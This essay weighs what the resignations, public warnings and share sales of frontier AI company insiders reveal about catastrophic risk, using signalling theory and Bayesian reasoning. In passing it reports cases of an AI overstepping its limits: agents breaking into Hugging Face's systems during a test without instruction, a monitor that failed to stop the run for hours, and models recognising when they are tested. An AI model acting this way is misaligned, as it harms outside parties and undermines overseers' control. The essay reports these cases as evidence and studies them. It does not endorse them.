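# Inferring risk from the revealed behavior of people building frontier AI

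## How an insider's action can count as evidence

A few frontier AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. Insiders are the current and former employees, executives and founders of these companies. Some have publicly warned of catastrophic risk, the chance that AI could cause human extinction or harm on a comparable scale. Outsiders cannot examine most of what insiders have seen, so they often look at what insiders do, including which jobs they take, whether they keep or sell their shares, which letters they sign and when they quit.

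People draw opposite conclusions from the same events. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the dangers of AI, two months before any of his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop*. One observer concludes that Coxon gave up money because of something he had learned at work. Another points out that thousands of colleagues, many working with the same models, stayed.

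Both observers want to know how likely a catastrophe is, but neither can learn this directly from a resignation. They have to infer what the insider believes from the act, and then infer something about the world from that belief. The second inference works only if insiders' fears depend on how dangerous the technology actually is. If a researcher would have been just as afraid of a harmless technology, their fear is not evidence of danger, even if it is sincere.

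An insider's act can also be evidence about something other than catastrophe. Company risk is the chance that a company fails, loses value or breaks its own rules. An executive who sells shares ahead of a weak quarter probably knows something about revenue and may know nothing about extinction. Company risk can even be low while catastrophic risk is high, because a model capable enough to be dangerous may also be very profitable until the danger arrives. Other acts reflect only how an insider feels about an employer. A researcher who leaves one frontier AI company for another shows a preference between employers but reveals very little about catastrophic risk, since the new job carries the same risk as the old one. Coxon kept these matters fairly separate when he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he feared what the pressure to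 race would lead to.

### From a choice to a belief

Economists infer people's preferences from their choices, a method called revealed preference. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed to study consumers through their purchases alone. If a shopper can afford either of two baskets of goods and buys one, the purchase reveals a preference for that basket, and a consistent shopper will not later buy the other while the first is still affordable. Samuelson wanted to rid economics of utility, which economists widely thought nobody could measure. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) recounts how the program ended up producing tools for deriving utility from records of choices.

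The main objection to the method is that a choice depends on both what a person wants and what the person believes, so an observer can't work out the wants without knowing the beliefs. Beck repeats an example from the philosopher Johanna Thoma in which Sam mistakes wasabi for avocado cream and eats a full spoon of it. An observer who concluded that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful would wrongly expect Sam to do it again. Models of consumer choice usually avoid this problem by assuming that shoppers know what they are buying. A similar assumption doesn't help with insiders, because their beliefs are what outsiders are trying to find out.

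A little algebra shows how much is missing. Suppose an employee resigns when

p × L > W

where p is the probability of catastrophe that the employee has in mind, L is how heavily the employee would weigh having helped to bring one about, and W is everything that staying is worth, including pay, friends, interesting work and any good the employee hopes to do from inside. A resignation then shows that p is greater than W/L, and nothing more. For an employee whose W/L is 0.5, the resignation implies a probability above 50%. For one with strong scruples or a dull job, whose W/L is 0.01, it implies only a probability above 1%. Staying works the same way in reverse. It puts a ceiling on p, but an outsider who does not know W and L cannot tell where the ceiling is.

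### When a cost makes an act informative

If resigning means forfeiting shares, W, the value of staying, is higher, so the resignation implies a higher minimum value of p. This is the intuition behind a costly signal, an act that would be too great a sacrifice for someone who did not hold the belief it conveys. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) is the classic analysis, and its central condition is stricter than this intuition.

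In Spence's example, an employer cannot tell apart two groups of applicants, one worth 1 each to the employer and the other worth 2. Education doesn't make anyone more productive, but an amount y of it costs the less productive group y and the more productive group only y/2. The employer decides to pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Without studying, any applicant gets 1. A less productive applicant who studies ends up with only 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, while a more productive one ends up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25. So only the more productive group studies, and the employer's rule sorts people correctly. Any threshold between 1 and 2 has the same effect, but everyone studies if it is below 1 and nobody does if it is above 2.

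The sorting depends on the difference between the two groups' costs. Spence points out that if education cost everyone the same, everyone would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it, no matter how expensive education was. He counts time and psychic strain among the costs. A person can also send a signal without meaning to. Spence notes that a characteristic may be a signal for some types of job but not others, because its cost can vary with one kind of ability and not another.

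The same reasoning applies to resignations. If two researchers with identical grants leave early, one because he is frightened of AI and the other because he is bored, they lose the same number of shares. The loss helps tell them apart only if the frightened one finds staying harder to bear. That is plausible, but leaving is also relatively easy for anyone who dislikes the work, has a better offer or has money from elsewhere. Coxon, for example, still held shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. A forfeited grant is therefore good evidence that a person badly wanted to leave, but weaker evidence of the reason.

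How much an insider gives up by acting matters more for some insiders than for others. In Spence's account, signaling costs take the place of the reputation for reliability that people build by appearing in a market repeatedly. A chief executive who talks about risk every month builds a record that outsiders can check. Most researchers resign in protest at most once, so a stranger has to judge them mostly by what they gave up.

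### What words can convey

Researchers who resign usually explain why, and insiders who stay give interviews and sign letters. Economists use the term cheap talk for a statement that its speaker loses nothing by making, whether it is true or false, so a warning that could get its speaker fired is not cheap talk. Cheap talk can still be informative. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modeled a well-informed sender whose message leads a receiver to take an action that affects them both, and found that messages are more informative when the two have more similar preferences.

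*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) illustrates the point with a company that must place a new employee, Sally, in a demanding job or an undemanding one. If Sally would enjoy only the job that suits her ability, she has no reason to lie and the company can believe her. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, the company learns nothing from her claim to be able. If she would like to exaggerate only somewhat, she can still tell the company something useful, but only in vague terms. Precise claims would fail because the company would discount them and she would inflate them to compensate.

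For example, suppose the listener thinks the true level of some risk is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the speaker wants the listener to believe a figure 0.1 above the truth. The listener can't rely on a precise number, but the words "low" and "high" can work if both people understand the dividing line to be 0.3. The listener then guesses the middle of each range, 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". A speaker who knows the risk is exactly 0.3 wants the listener to believe 0.4, which is halfway between those guesses, and so is indifferent between the two words. Speakers do better with "low" if the risk is below 0.3 and with "high" if it is above, so they truthfully report which range it is in. If the speaker wants to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, no dividing line works and the listener learns nothing.

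Farrell and Rabin concede that game theory permits a listener to disbelieve everything, but they regard that as absurd between people who share a language. They argue that in practice listeners start from the ordinary meaning of the words and ask, "Why would she want me to think that?" They add that people seem to lie less than the theory predicts. How much an insider's warning counts as evidence therefore depends largely on whether the speaker would want to overstate or understate the risk, and by how much.

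### Leaving and speaking up

In his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people who are unhappy with an organization can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. Loyalty affects which they choose. Lowenstein (2025) gives the example of a diner who tells the waitress that the hamburger is overcooked. Her message is clear even if nobody acts on it. If she stops coming instead, the staff have to guess why. *Models of Man and Models of Policy* similarly describes exit as an ambiguous signal and voice as "rich in information".

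Speaking up carries more weight when the speaker could credibly leave, but an organization that makes leaving easy tends to hear fewer complaints because the people who would have complained have left. Lowenstein mentions that governments such as Cuba's have tolerated some emigration for this reason.

When an insider leaves without comment, outsiders don't learn why. Coxon both quit and spoke out. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on getting AI systems to behave as their developers intend), spoke out but stayed at the company. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he replied publicly that Coxon was correct. Anyone who counted only departures would put the two men on opposite sides.

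### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule gives a way to say how much an act should change an outsider's mind. In odds form it is

odds after the act = odds before the act × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the act if the risk is high, divided by its probability if the risk is low. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk is high, or odds of 1 to 4. An insider then does something that had a 30% chance of happening if the risk is high and a 10% chance if it is low. The ratio is 3, so the outsider's odds should rise to 3 to 4, or about 43%. If the act had been equally likely either way, whether at 30% or at 1%, the ratio would have been 1 and the outsider would have learned nothing about the risk, even if the act was dramatic.

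An outsider has to work out the likelihood ratio separately for each hypothesis. A resignation might be three times as likely if the employer treats its staff badly, but barely more likely if catastrophic risk is high.

The rule also helps with the disagreement over Coxon and his colleagues. Imagine a company with 1,000 employees, each of whom has a 0.3% chance of resigning over safety if the risk is high and a 0.1% chance if it is low. One resignation, taken alone, triples the odds of high risk. But we should expect about three resignations if the risk is high and about one if it is low. When exactly one person resigns and 999 stay, the whole record multiplies the odds by roughly 0.4, so an outsider who considers everyone should become less worried. Observers who look at the person who left are using different data from those who look at the people who stayed. The 0.4 figure assumes that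 employees decide independently, which people who share information, friends and a pay scheme do not.

### How frontier AI companies pay their staff

Staff receive a salary and, in many cases, a grant of shares or of rights to shares. The grant vests, meaning that portions of it become the employee's own after set periods in the job. At Anthropic nothing vests in the first six months, Coxon told Axios, and he left after four. As an illustration, a hypothetical grant of 4,800 shares might vest in equal monthly portions over four years, with nothing released before the sixth month. An employee who leaves after four months keeps no shares, one who leaves after six months keeps 600, and one who leaves after two years keeps 2,400 and forfeits the rest.

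How much money someone gives up by resigning therefore depends heavily on when they resign. Axios contrasted Coxon with other researchers, particularly from Google, who had resigned over safety after years of work, and so presumably after their shares had vested. People who leave with vested shares also keep a financial interest in the company they may be criticizing.

Keeping company shares is evidence of an insider's beliefs only if the insider could have sold them. A private company's shares do not trade on an exchange, and the company usually restricts who may buy them. Its staff mostly have to wait for a tender offer, an organized sale in which they may sell shares at a fixed price, often only up to a limit. If the company later lists on a stock market, a lock-up generally follows, during which insiders may sell few or none of their shares. Someone who keeps shares through a lock-up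 has not chosen to keep them, while someone who declines to sell at a tender offer has. Even a sale is ambiguous, because an employee whose salary and savings both depend on one company has good reason to sell some shares whatever he or she thinks about AI.

Four readings of insiders' behavior draw on these ideas. The first is that resignations over safety signal real danger, because people who know the technology well are giving up pay and position to warn about it. The second is that insiders who hold shares do not expect a catastrophe, since one would make the shares worthless. The third, more skeptical reading is that insiders' public warnings come from speculation, shared culture or commercial interest rather than from evidence. The people who give those warnings dispute this. The fourth is that insiders who stay may still believe the risk is high, because they may expect the work to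 go ahead regardless and hope to make it safer from within.

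## The case that resignations over safety signal real danger

Since 2023, a series of researchers have left Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and warned the public about the technology they had been building. The first reading takes these exits largely at face value. The people who left had worked on the models or on making them safe, they gave up well-paid, sought-after jobs, and many of them described the same danger. Outsiders should expect to see roughly this pattern if AI is as risky as these researchers think, and would need some other explanation for it if AI isn't.

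A quarrel with a manager could explain one resignation, and a bad year at one company could explain several, but neither explains why people left Google in 2023, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in 2026 with similar warnings. Resentment is also a poor explanation, because people with a grudge don't usually volunteer favorable remarks about a company or its staff. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reports that David Robinson, who left OpenAI in the autumn of 2026, described his former colleagues as smart people who work hard and try to make good choices. Jacob Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety.

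If the danger is real, the people whose job is to look for it should see it first and leave at a higher rate than other staff. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that almost half of the company's staff working on the long-term dangers of AI had left. Whether their departures are evidence of real danger depends on why they left.

### From Hinton to Adler

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about risk, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). He had believed that general AI was decades away but was now shortening that estimate, and he put the odds of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10% to 20%. He was 75 and had been on Google's payroll for about ten years, so the money probably mattered little to him. His warning carried weight mainly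 because it went against his own life's work.

The next departures came from OpenAI. In 2023 the company had set up a "superalignment" team to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment. That November Sutskever and other directors fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024.

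Leike left OpenAI after more than three years because, he wrote, "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He added that his team had struggled to get enough computing power for its research, and that he had disagreed with the leadership about priorities for some time before reaching a breaking point.

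Sutskever gave no such reason. In his farewell post he said he was confident that OpenAI would build AI that was safe and beneficial, and by January 2025 he had still not publicly criticized the company's approach to safety (Nolan, 2025, *Another OpenAI researcher quits*). Outsiders asked "What did Ilya see?", a question Fortune (2024) used as a heading in its report on his exit. He has not answered it publicly. Leike soon joined Anthropic and Sutskever founded a new company to build superintelligence, so both men evidently thought someone should keep building very powerful AI, but under different leadership.

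Kokotajlo's exit is better evidence that resignations over safety signal real danger. He joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on governance and resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as autonomous systems able to do most economically valuable work. He refused to sign an exit agreement that would have stopped him from criticizing OpenAI, even though he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's net worth.

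Four months later, Kokotajlo explained why he left to Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*. His doubts had begun before the attempt to remove Altman, but the aftermath, in which three directors focused on AGI safety lost their seats, "sort of sealed the deal". He said there was a chilling effect on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what could be published. He was also disappointed that OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the most powerful models. As he understood the plan in 2022, companies would study the long-term risks, commit voluntarily to responses if models crossed dangerous thresholds, and then offer those commitments as a template for law. He called OpenAI's later conduct "in some sense" a betrayal of that plan. He thought he had probably done some good at the company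 and regretted only not leaving sooner.

In the same interview, Kokotajlo said that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI remained, and that most of the others had left within a few months. He described them as "sort of individually giving up", without coordinating. He could not speak for all of them, but he suspected that most shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready to handle it. OpenAI responded that it was proud of its record and believed in its scientific approach to risk.

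The count of about 14 departures from OpenAI's safety staff is one former employee's estimate, and it includes people who left for any reason. One of them was John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who went to Anthropic and said publicly that he was not leaving because of a lack of support for alignment research. The estimate is good evidence that the safety staff shrank quickly, but much weaker evidence of how many of those who left thought a catastrophe was likely.

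Steven Adler left OpenAI in late 2024, after four years leading safety work on product launches and longer-term systems, and announced his departure in January 2025. He objected more to the competition around OpenAI than to the company itself. He called a race to AGI "a very risky gamble, with huge downside" and wrote that no company had a solution to alignment. He argued that even if one company wants to be careful, its rivals may cut corners to catch up, which pushes everyone to speed up. He said the pace terrified him, and that when he thought about saving for retirement, he wondered whether humanity would last that long.

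### Two exits in one week

In February 2026 two more researchers resigned within days of each other. Mrinank Sharma, who had been at Anthropic since 2023 and led its safeguards research, left with plans to study poetry. He warned in a letter that "the world is in peril" from several interconnected crises, of which AI was only one. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that he gave no specific reason for leaving. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, and that he felt constant pressure to set aside what mattered most.

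Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist who had spent about two years at OpenAI, was much more specific. She resigned in a *New York Times* essay because the company had begun to put advertisements in ChatGPT. She argued that people had confided in the chatbot to an unprecedented degree, and that OpenAI, despite promising to label the ads and keep them out of the answers, was building a business with strong incentives to break those promises. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* reports her resignation and Sharma's alongside the departures of two co-founders of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, who left the same week with friendly farewells. Musk implied that he had pushed them out. Anyone counting that week's departures would have found four alarming signals, of which at most one, Sharma's, had anything to do with catastrophic risk.

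A month later Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led OpenAI's robotics hardware since November 2024, resigned over the company's dealings with the Pentagon. She was worried about surveillance and autonomous weapons (Goldman, 2026, *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about surveillance and autonomous weapons*). A resignation like hers can be principled and involve personal sacrifice without being evidence about whether AI might escape human control.

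### Coxon's resignation

Coxon had spent three years on pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. He did most of that work at OpenAI and the last four months at Anthropic. On September 8, 2026, he announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He feared recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems automatically improve their own capabilities, and expected it to produce systems that could "hack anything" and acquire real power, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026).

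He accused both employers of acting irresponsibly, but for different reasons. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He thought Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but had locked themselves into a race because they believed nobody else would be as responsible if they got there first. He asked researchers at both companies to consider whether to carry on quietly because the work was "happening anyway" or use the moment to demand different conditions.

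The timing of Coxon's resignation is more informative than the resignation itself. He quit after four months, two months before he would have received the first portion of his share grant, while Anthropic was preparing a stock market listing at a valuation that Nolan reported could approach $2 trillion. A frightened employee and a bored one would lose the same shares by quitting at that point, but the bored one could wait two months, collect the first portion and then leave.

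Coxon's decision has at least two explanations. He may have thought that two months mattered, or that he could not in good conscience work through them. He may also have wanted to be able to say that he had no stake in the company. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios. That motive is honest, and having no stake answers the suspicion that warnings about powerful AI are advertising. But if that was his reason, his decision shows how much he wanted people to believe him rather than how likely a catastrophe is.

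The OpenAI shares that Coxon kept softened the loss, but they also make it hard to find a financial motive for the post. Someone trying to raise the shares' value by hurting a competitor would not have called OpenAI irresponsible too, or said that its staff took the dangers less seriously than Anthropic's did.

Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, so his resignation is evidence of what he expected rather than of misconduct there. He predicted that a company under pressure to race would eventually have to cut corners or skip steps in overseeing its models. He thought that what "sometimes feels like" excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China was already helping to justify pushing ahead. His closest thing to an inside observation was that models now know when developers are testing them and think about it, which he called "just a daily fact of working with these AIs".

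### Robinson's resignation

Robinson's essay in *The Atlantic*, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", appeared less than a month later, on October 3, 2026. He had spent three and a half years at OpenAI and had helped draft its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. He had also overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, so few people are likely to have read more of OpenAI's internal safety evidence.

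He objected to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing systems and strengthening safeguards when problems emerge. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as arguing that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as systems become more capable. He wanted safeguards closer to those of nuclear power and aviation. Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) reports the company's reply that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

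As evidence, Robinson cited an incident in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. According to 新智元's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese account of the essay, Robinson wrote that OpenAI tightened its controls afterward but that they soon failed again. A monitoring system raised the alarm but did not shut the model down, and someone stopped the run by hand two and a half hours later. He also wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague with practical experience in keeping aircraft safe or preventing reactor meltdowns.

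### What the exits allege

The table lists the main departures, what each person alleged, and what they offered in support. Everyone listed gave up a salary and probably some unvested shares. The third column includes only publicly known losses.

| Exit | Time at company | Publicly known loss of shares | Main allegation | Support offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, Google, 2023 | About 10 years | None | Catastrophic risk | Forecast |
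| Leike, OpenAI, 2024 | Over 3 years | None | Broken promises on resources and priorities | Checkable fact |
| Sutskever, OpenAI, 2024 | Over 8 years | None | None in public | None |
| Kokotajlo, OpenAI, 2024 | About 2 years | Risked about 85% of family's net worth | Catastrophic risk; company not ready for AGI | Forecast, later a staff count |
| Adler, OpenAI, announced 2025 | 4 years | None | Catastrophic risk from a race | Forecast |
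| Sharma, Anthropic, 2026 | Since 2023 | None | General unease | None |
| Hitzig, OpenAI, 2026 | About 2 years | None | Advertising | Checkable fact and forecast |
| Coxon, Anthropic, 2026 | 4 months | Entire Anthropic grant | Catastrophic risk from a race | Forecast, colleagues' beliefs |
| Robinson, OpenAI, 2026 | 3.5 years | None | Catastrophic risk from careless culture | Checkable facts and forecast |

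Five of the nine resignations concern catastrophe. Leike's is borderline, because he accused OpenAI of having the wrong priorities, but the team he thought it was neglecting existed to prevent a catastrophe.

The sorting changes the estimate a good deal. If an outsider decides that each resignation should multiply the odds of high catastrophic risk by 1.5, nine independent resignations would multiply them by about 38, and five by about 7.6. But the five are not independent. Kokotajlo, Adler and Robinson were all at OpenAI during the crisis over Altman, and Coxon spent most of his three years there before moving to Anthropic. If these four are passing on the same evidence and count as one, adding Hinton makes two, and the multiplier falls to about 2.3. The right figure is probably between 2.3 and 7.6, before any allowance for the people who stayed. Their shared history at OpenAI also weakens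 the claim that similar warnings came from three separate companies, since it covers four of the five people who gave them.

The argument from costly signals is weaker than the length of the list suggests, because only Kokotajlo and Coxon have publicly described putting shares at stake. *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (爱范儿, 2026) reports that after Robinson's essay appeared, some readers demanded that anyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience disclose how many shares they hold and have cashed in. One joked, unkindly, that people find their moral compass once their descendants no longer need to work. The request for disclosure is reasonable, because outsiders usually can't tell how much a person gave up by leaving.

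Some departures of safety staff don't belong in such a table. Just before the essay appeared, OpenAI fired three safety researchers and said they had mishandled sensitive information. Joshua Achiam, the company's former chief futurist, replied that OpenAI had disclosed too little for anyone to judge whether such a drastic step was justified. Until it discloses more, outsiders can't tell whether those firings are warnings.

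### Facts and forecasts

Of Leike's complaints, the one about resources has been the easiest for outsiders to check. When OpenAI announced the superalignment team, it pledged 20% of its computing power to the team's work. According to Tech Brew, the *New Yorker* later reported that the team received only about 1% to 2%.

According to The Next Web, OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team in May 2024; its AGI readiness team in October 2024, when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned; and its mission alignment team in February 2026, after 16 months. Gizmodo also remarked on how the company keeps losing its safety leaders. But dissolving a team does not necessarily end its work. Kokotajlo acknowledged that some of the superalignment staff had moved to teams where they could continue similar projects. Brundage, in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, described recent additions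 to the board as steps in the right direction.

These facts are good evidence about company risk because OpenAI broke its own commitment. Inferring catastrophic risk from them also requires assuming that the neglected research was necessary, which skeptics denied in 2024. Goldman reports that Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, all prominent AI researchers, thought AGI was still decades away and the attention to its dangers overblown. If they were right, OpenAI broke a promise when it withheld computing power from the superalignment team, but did little to raise the risk of catastrophe. Their position has been harder to defend since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents got out of a test and into another company's systems without being told to.

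Hinton, Adler and Coxon relied mainly on forecasts, which nobody can check until it is too late to be useful. The forecasts still have some value because all three knew the technology well. But an outsider who accepts them is trusting the forecasters' judgment, and would have much the same reason to trust it if they had published the same views without resigning.

The allegations that outsiders can check most easily, about computing power and advertisements, bear least directly on catastrophe, while the warnings about extinction rest mostly on judgment. Robinson comes closest to making a checkable allegation that bears on catastrophe. He says an alarm went unanswered for two and a half hours, which OpenAI's own records could confirm or refute, and which concerns the company's ability to stop a misbehaving model. His further claim that such failures will grow with the models' capabilities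 until one is irreversible is still a forecast.

### Did Coxon offer any evidence?

Several journalists complained that Coxon had offered nothing new. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, wrote that his post was vague. It contained no emails, screenshots or examples of executives ignoring a warning, and it named no project that anyone could shut down. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" and predicted that it would lead to terrible policy. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said that Coxon was not a whistleblower at all, because he had revealed no private information about either company. The complaint was not new. In 2024 Platformer, a technology newsletter, had run a piece about an earlier group of leavers under the title *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*

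One reply is that the conduct of Coxon's colleagues is itself the evidence. His post claimed that people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade and are building it anyway. Outsiders could not easily have known this, but the claim was checkable. Within days, several of Anthropic's own safety researchers had publicly agreed with much of his account while keeping their jobs. The danger he described can also arise without wrongdoing. If every company races because it expects the others to race, the outcome can be terrible even when each follows its own rules, so there may be no incriminating email to leak.

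This reply has some merit, but it also weakens the reading it defends. If colleagues who stayed are about as worried as Coxon, then a higher estimate of the risk doesn't explain why he left and they didn't. He may have had stronger scruples, or less faith in what he could achieve from inside. His resignation then adds little to the evidence outsiders already have about the level of risk from his colleagues' statements. Much of its value as evidence may be that it prompted those statements, which show that insiders are afraid but not whether their fear is well founded.

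A more practical defense of vagueness is that people who leave frontier AI companies often remain bound by confidentiality agreements, as Kokotajlo did, so a lack of detail may reflect legal caution as much as having nothing to tell. Forlini, who credited Coxon for giving up his shares, suggested that a post with few details might also make it easier for others to speak, because they would not feel they had to prove everything first. Robinson published details a few weeks later, although nothing indicates that Coxon's example prompted him.

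### The size of the audience

Coxon's post had more than 150 million views within days, by Forlini's count. Leike's had drawn 6.1 million in 2024, and Sharma's letter about 1 million in its first 48 hours. Lichtenberg gives good reasons to doubt that the most widely viewed warning was the best supported. More senior people had made much the same argument several times since 2023. The difference was that by September 2026 the public had turned against the data centers that AI companies were building, with more than 70% of respondents in some polls opposed to having one nearby.

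Lichtenberg also cites the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein on availability cascades, in which a claim seems more plausible just because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the view count isn't evidence against Coxon either. But anyone who weighted these exits by audience would give Coxon's forecast about 25 times the weight of Leike's complaint about resources, the one that later reporting on OpenAI's computing power supported.

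## The case that insiders' shareholdings show they do not expect catastrophe

Only a handful of the thousands of employees at frontier AI companies have resigned over safety. Most of the rest own shares in their employer, and for many of them those shares are worth far more than everything else they own. Human extinction would make the shares worthless, so people who expected it within a few years would presumably sell as much stock as the rules allowed, spend the money and stop saving for old age. Insiders seem instead to keep much of their stock and plan for long lives. Proponents of this argument conclude that insiders don't expect a catastrophe, whatever some of them say in public.

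The argument is appealing partly because it draws on evidence from nearly all employees. Everyone with vested shares has to decide what to do with them, whereas a resignation is evidence about only one person. These decisions are also hard to dismiss as posturing, because most staff make them in private and can lose a lot of money if they choose badly.

The economist Tyler Cowen has made a version of this argument about people who predict an AI catastrophe, whether or not they work in the industry. He asks whether they are short the market, meaning they have bet on share prices falling. People inside OpenAI have drawn a narrower conclusion, about company risk rather than catastrophic risk. When staff sold fewer shares in 2025 than the company had allowed, colleagues saw this as a vote of confidence in its long-term prospects, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI completes $6.6B share sale at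 $500B valuation*.

### Pensions, children and bunkers

The evidence about how insiders plan their lives is anecdotal, and some of it points the other way. The person who most clearly behaves as the argument predicts works outside the companies. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, told *The Atlantic* in 2025 that he puts no money into a 401(k), the standard American retirement account, because he doesn't expect the world to be around. Steven Adler, a former insider, said only that thinking about retirement made him wonder whether humanity would last that long.

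Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025) recounts that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told colleagues in 2023 that they would build a bunker before releasing AGI. Sam Altman, another co-founder, told the *New Yorker* in 2016 that he had guns, gold, antibiotics, gas masks, and land on the California coast that he could fly to. But Altman has also invested $180 million in a company that aims to add ten years to healthy human life, and in February 2025 he announced the birth of a son.

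A few stories about famous people are weak evidence of how thousands of less prominent employees save. The stories are also hard to interpret. A bunker could help someone survive a war or a pandemic, but not an AI that kills everyone, so building one suggests fear of a different disaster. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of catastrophe might still have a child, because they think the child will probably grow up. Saving for retirement can also make sense for someone who gives humanity only a 70% chance of lasting until then. If their employer adds 50 cents to every dollar they contribute, they can expect $1.05 back for each dollar, before any investment growth.

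### Sales before a listing

In October 2025, OpenAI held a tender offer that let current and former staff sell up to $10.3 billion of shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. They sold about $6.6 billion, or 64% of the maximum. *OpenAI valuation reaches $500 billion, topping Musk's SpaceX* (Ghaffary, 2025) cites a person familiar with the sale, who said the shortfall could reflect confidence in the "long-term viability of the business".

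More than 600 people sold shares, and about 75 of them sold $30 million each, the most OpenAI allowed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*. Those 75 accounted for about $2.25 billion, a third of the money. The others sold about $8 million each on average. OpenAI had recently tripled the limit from $10 million, so people who reached the new limit may well have wanted to sell more, and outsiders can't tell how much more. Staff also had to hold shares for at least two years before selling, so recent recruits had to keep all their stock.

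Hundreds of insiders sold millions of dollars of stock when they had the chance. This counts against a strong version of the argument, in which insiders refuse to sell their shares. But these figures don't show whether the sellers feared a catastrophe or had an ordinary reason to sell, such as buying a house.

In August 2026 OpenAI bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former staff at a valuation of $852 billion (CTech, *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*). The shares sold made up about 0.8% of the company's value, down from 1.3% in the 2025 offer. This drop could have causes other than growing confidence. OpenAI's budget may have limited the total, since the company was now the buyer, whereas outside investors had bought the shares in 2025. Staff also had a new reason to wait, because Altman had told them in June that he expected OpenAI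 to list on the stock market "within the next year" (PYMNTS, *OpenAI CEO Tells Staff to Expect IPO ‘Within the Next Year’*, 2026).

Anthropic's staff had a similar choice in early 2026, when investors reportedly wanted to buy $5 billion to $6 billion of their shares, but staff sold less than that. 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the technology news site The Information, says some may have held on because they expected a better price after a listing. The price did rise 41%, from the equivalent of $58.90 a share in that spring's private funding round to $83 when the company listed in November. An employee who foresaw this had a strong reason to wait a few months, even if they also expected a catastrophe in the 2030s.

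### Anthropic's listing

The listing produced the best public evidence about insiders' sales, because American securities law requires a company to disclose them in its prospectus, the document describing the offering to investors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, said that some existing shareholders would sell but left the number of shares blank. The closing notice from Anthropic (2026) gives the number as 23,648,646, sold at $83 each for about $1.96 billion. Seven co-founders sold equal amounts, so each sold 3,378,378 shares for about $280 million before fees and tax.

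*Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists what each founder held at the end of September, from about 232 million shares for Sam McCandlish to 244 million for Tom Brown. Those figures include a few million options and shares close to vesting. On that basis, each founder sold between 1.4% and 1.5% of their stake and kept the rest.

The founders' sales are weak evidence that seven people who know the technology extremely well each chose to bet more than 98% of an enormous fortune on the future. The seven sales were identical, so they look like one joint decision rather than seven independent ones. The founders also seem to have settled on a round sum of money, with the percentage following from the share price. Anthropic's filing of November 10 proposed a price between $70 and $78, and 3,378,378 shares at the $74 midpoint come to almost exactly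 $250 million.

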